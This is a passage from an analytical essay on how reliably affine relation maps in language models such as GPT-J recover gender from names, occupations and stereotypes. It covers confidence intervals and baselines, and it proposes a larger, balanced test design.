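With p = 9/11, n = 11 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 52% to 95%. A map could score about 52% without using the name, by always giving the more common gender. Nineteen names can't split evenly between two genders, so that answer is right for at least ten of them, or 53%.

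The next table applies the same formula to all six relations, using the nearest whole number of subjects.

| Relation | Approximate score in one test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Name to birthplace | 16 of 17 | 73% to 99% |
| Occupation to gender | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Name to religion | 14 of 17 | 59% to 94% |
| Name to gender | 9 of 11 | 52% to 95% |
| Characteristic to gender | 12 of 16 | 51% to 90% |
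| Occupation to age | 18 of 26 | 50% to 83% |

These intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers picked the subjects by hand, and people who write such a list tend to think of clear cases first.

Hernandez and colleagues repeated every measurement 24 times. Each time, they drew a new set of eight examples from the same 19 names and tested the map on the other 11. Any two test sets share at least three names, and about six on average. Repetition makes the results depend less on which examples were drawn, but it can't show how well the map would work on a name outside the 19.

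The reported standard deviation across repetitions is 16 points. If the map got the same 80% of the names right every time, drawing different test names would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points. The map itself must therefore change considerably with the eight names used to build it. We would expect less variation if GPT-J had one clean linear readout of gender that eight examples were enough to find.

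The same problem is worse in the later results for OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues scored the map for names on 19 names, only three of which were new to it. They also kept the best of 36 settings. If 36 maps guessed genders at random, the best would get about 14 of the 19 names right on average, or 74%. The real settings resemble one another, so choosing the best inflates the score by less than this, but a score in the seventies would still mean very little.

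### Right by elimination

Of the relations that Rohweder and colleagues compared with the entity lens's predictions, name to gender exceeded its prediction by the most, 29 percentage points. They suggest that a map can be faithful "by elimination" when there are very few possible answers. For gender, the constant b puts "man" and "woman" ahead of every other word, and the subject only determines which of the two ranks first.

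If the map beats the majority baseline, elimination can't be the whole explanation, because the map's output must also depend on something about the name. But elimination makes a very weak signal enough. For birthplace, a slightly wrong output could land on any of seven wrong countries, whereas for gender, an output only has to fall on the right side of one boundary.

The lens may also underestimate how well names encode gender. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that a name could encode gender well without being "known for" it. They also looked only for the exact word the model gave, so if the model answered "woman", a high rank for "female" or "girl" didn't count. The 29-point gap is therefore a reason to check the gender result against a constant answer, but it doesn't prove that the map doesn't use the name.

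The result for occupation to age is more suspicious. The map chose correctly between two possible answers only 68% of the time. Its score had a standard deviation of 3 points across repetitions, less than the 4 or so that drawing different test occupations would produce by itself. So there is no sign that the map's answers changed with the examples used to build it. A map that gave every occupation the same answer would produce similar scores if that answer were right about two thirds of the time. Publishing the map's individual answers would show whether this map did so.

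Edits for the same relation succeeded 100% of the time. The two results are compatible because edits don't use the constant b. But a reader who saw only the causality score would think age was one of the best-understood attributes in GPT-J.

### Gender before the first layer

For names, edits worked best on the input embedding, the token's starting vector. The same was true of only one other relation in the dataset, which links presidents to their election years.

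The input embedding of a one-token name is the same in every sentence, so any gender information in it belongs to the word, much as it did in the word vectors of 2013. The model still learned this association in training. But the gender information that a map recovers from this embedding is not an inference about a person, or even the result of enrichment, because no layer has added anything yet.

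This also affects what the 94% edit success can show. The edits use only 17 directions of the map, so their success suggests that a small part of a name's input embedding carries most of what matters for this question. Replacing the whole embedding of "John" with that of "Mary" would be the same as typing "Mary" in the prompt, so it would be no surprise if GPT-J then answered "woman". The edits' success is little evidence of what the model computes from the embedding afterwards.

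The choice of layer doesn't show that gender is missing from later layers. Edits generally work best at early layers, and the larger studies of names and users found gender in later hidden states. If the map had been chosen for the most faithful output instead of the most successful edits, it might well have used a later layer.

### Three things called gender

The novelist Evelyn Waugh was a soldier in the Second World War. Evelyn is mostly a woman's name, soldiers are stereotypically men, and Waugh was a man. "Gender" can refer to any of these three facts, which don't always match.

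The usual gender of a name is a fact about a population, which researchers can check against records.

A stereotype about an occupation is a belief that could be compared with either the share of women in the job or people's ratings of how feminine the job seems. These two standards can differ. In the biographies that An and colleagues used, for instance, 49% of physicians and 46% of painters are women, so stereotyping either job as male or female would badly misdescribe the people in the sample.

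A person's first name or job does not establish their gender. An and colleagues warn that the gender a model associates with a name may differ from how the person identifies, and they discourage using a model's gender predictions to classify people.

In the original dataset, the relation from names to gender concerns the usual gender of a name, while those from occupations, characteristics and degrees to gender concern stereotypes. None of the seven relations is about particular people. Christ and colleagues added five that are, with 118 subjects in all. The maps for these five formed a separate group from the maps for stereotypes, so a result about occupations may not hold for particular people.

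Even the five new relations may not test knowledge of individuals. Most famous women have women's first names, so a map could give the right gender from the first name alone. George Eliot and Evelyn Waugh would be useful test cases because their first names suggest the wrong gender, but a few such exceptions would barely affect an average. The larger dataset also leaves out the original list of 19 first names, so its results can't show whether a map built from first names works on famous people.

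Hernandez and colleagues suggest that their maps could reveal a model's hidden biases and that edits might reduce them, though they warn that such changes could be superficial. A map that captures the stereotype of a nurse could help with an audit of stereotypes, but it would be unsuitable for checking whether a model correctly represents the nurse in a particular story as a man.

### What the edits and other models add

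The high causality scores are the best reason to trust these small tests. An edit that does nothing scores zero, no matter how common one answer is, so the majority baseline can't explain scores of 94% to 100%.

Some of the successes might come from GPT-J defaulting to "man" when an edit damages the representation of "Mary". The same damage wouldn't make GPT-J describe "John" as a woman. If the tests included a fair number of edits in each direction, a score of 94% would require most edits in both directions to work. Reporting the two directions separately would help show whether the default explains some of the successes, as would a comparison with random edits of the same size.

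Edits succeeded at a similarly high rate for currencies, even though the map for currencies was much less faithful than the one for gender. The edits are good evidence that some direction in the subject's vector controls the answer to the gender question, but it remains uncertain how well the map recovers gender from a new name.

Agreement between models is a weaker defence. The scores for each relation correlate between models, though only at 0.58 between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, and these correlations cover the whole dataset, of which the gender relations are a small part. Testing three models on the same 19 names also doesn't increase the number of names tested. The agreement does show that the labels aren't peculiar to one model, since GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-13B gave the listed gender for an average of 10.7, 11.0 and 10.8 of the 11 names.

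Studies with hundreds of names are better evidence that gender is linearly decodable. But they used probes and gender axes, so they don't show how faithful an affine map built from eight names would be.

### A test that would be adequate

A margin of error of 5 points would be small enough for most purposes. For a score near 80%, the number of test subjects this requires is roughly

n = z² p(1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

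So a study needs about 250 names that were not used to build the map. The 470 names from An and colleagues would be a good starting point. Researchers should choose the layer and β on a separate set of names, and report results only on the 250.

Half of the test names should be ones for which the model answers "woman" and half ones for which it answers "man", so that a map that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Balancing the names by recorded gender wouldn't be enough if the model gives one answer more often than the other. Even with balanced names, a map might only detect spelling, such as a final "a" in women's names. Joshua, Luca, Ingrid and Carmen are exceptions to that pattern. Leaving such names out when building the map and then testing it on them would show whether it detects more than the final "a".

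*ProText* (2026), a benchmark for measuring misgendering in long texts, provides ready-made lists of occupations. It classes astronaut, auto mechanic and barber as stereotypically masculine, babysitter, ballet dancer and yoga teacher as stereotypically feminine, and acupuncturist, artist and attorney as neutral. The lists draw on US labour statistics and a study of the genders people associate with occupations. The neutral occupations are especially useful because the model's choice between "man" and "woman" is less predictable from stereotypes, so a map has to reflect the model's own behaviour to match it.

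Tests should also vary the wording of the prompt, since no published rewording test of affine maps covers gender. A map built with one template should work unchanged on other templates that ask for the same answer words. When the answer words change, for example from "man" and "woman" to "brother" and "sister", researchers can compare the single direction that each map reduces to. They should also record how much probability the model gives to all other words, such as "person".

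Finally, the test needs contexts in which the three kinds of gender conflict. The clues have to come before the name, because a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. In each context, the researcher would read the hidden state at the name and ask for the person's gender.

| Context | Usual gender of the name | Stereotype of the occupation | Gender of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
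| The mechanic, my sister Anna | woman | man | woman |
| The babysitter, my brother Evelyn | woman | woman | man |
| The babysitter, my brother David | man | woman | man |

Each column has a different pattern of answers, so the map's output would show which kind of gender it tracks. The comparison works only where the model answers correctly about the person, because a map that copies the model's mistakes would also give wrong answers.

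The best map for names in GPT-J uses the input embedding. "Evelyn" has the same input embedding after "my brother" as after "my sister", so any map that uses it must give both people the same gender.
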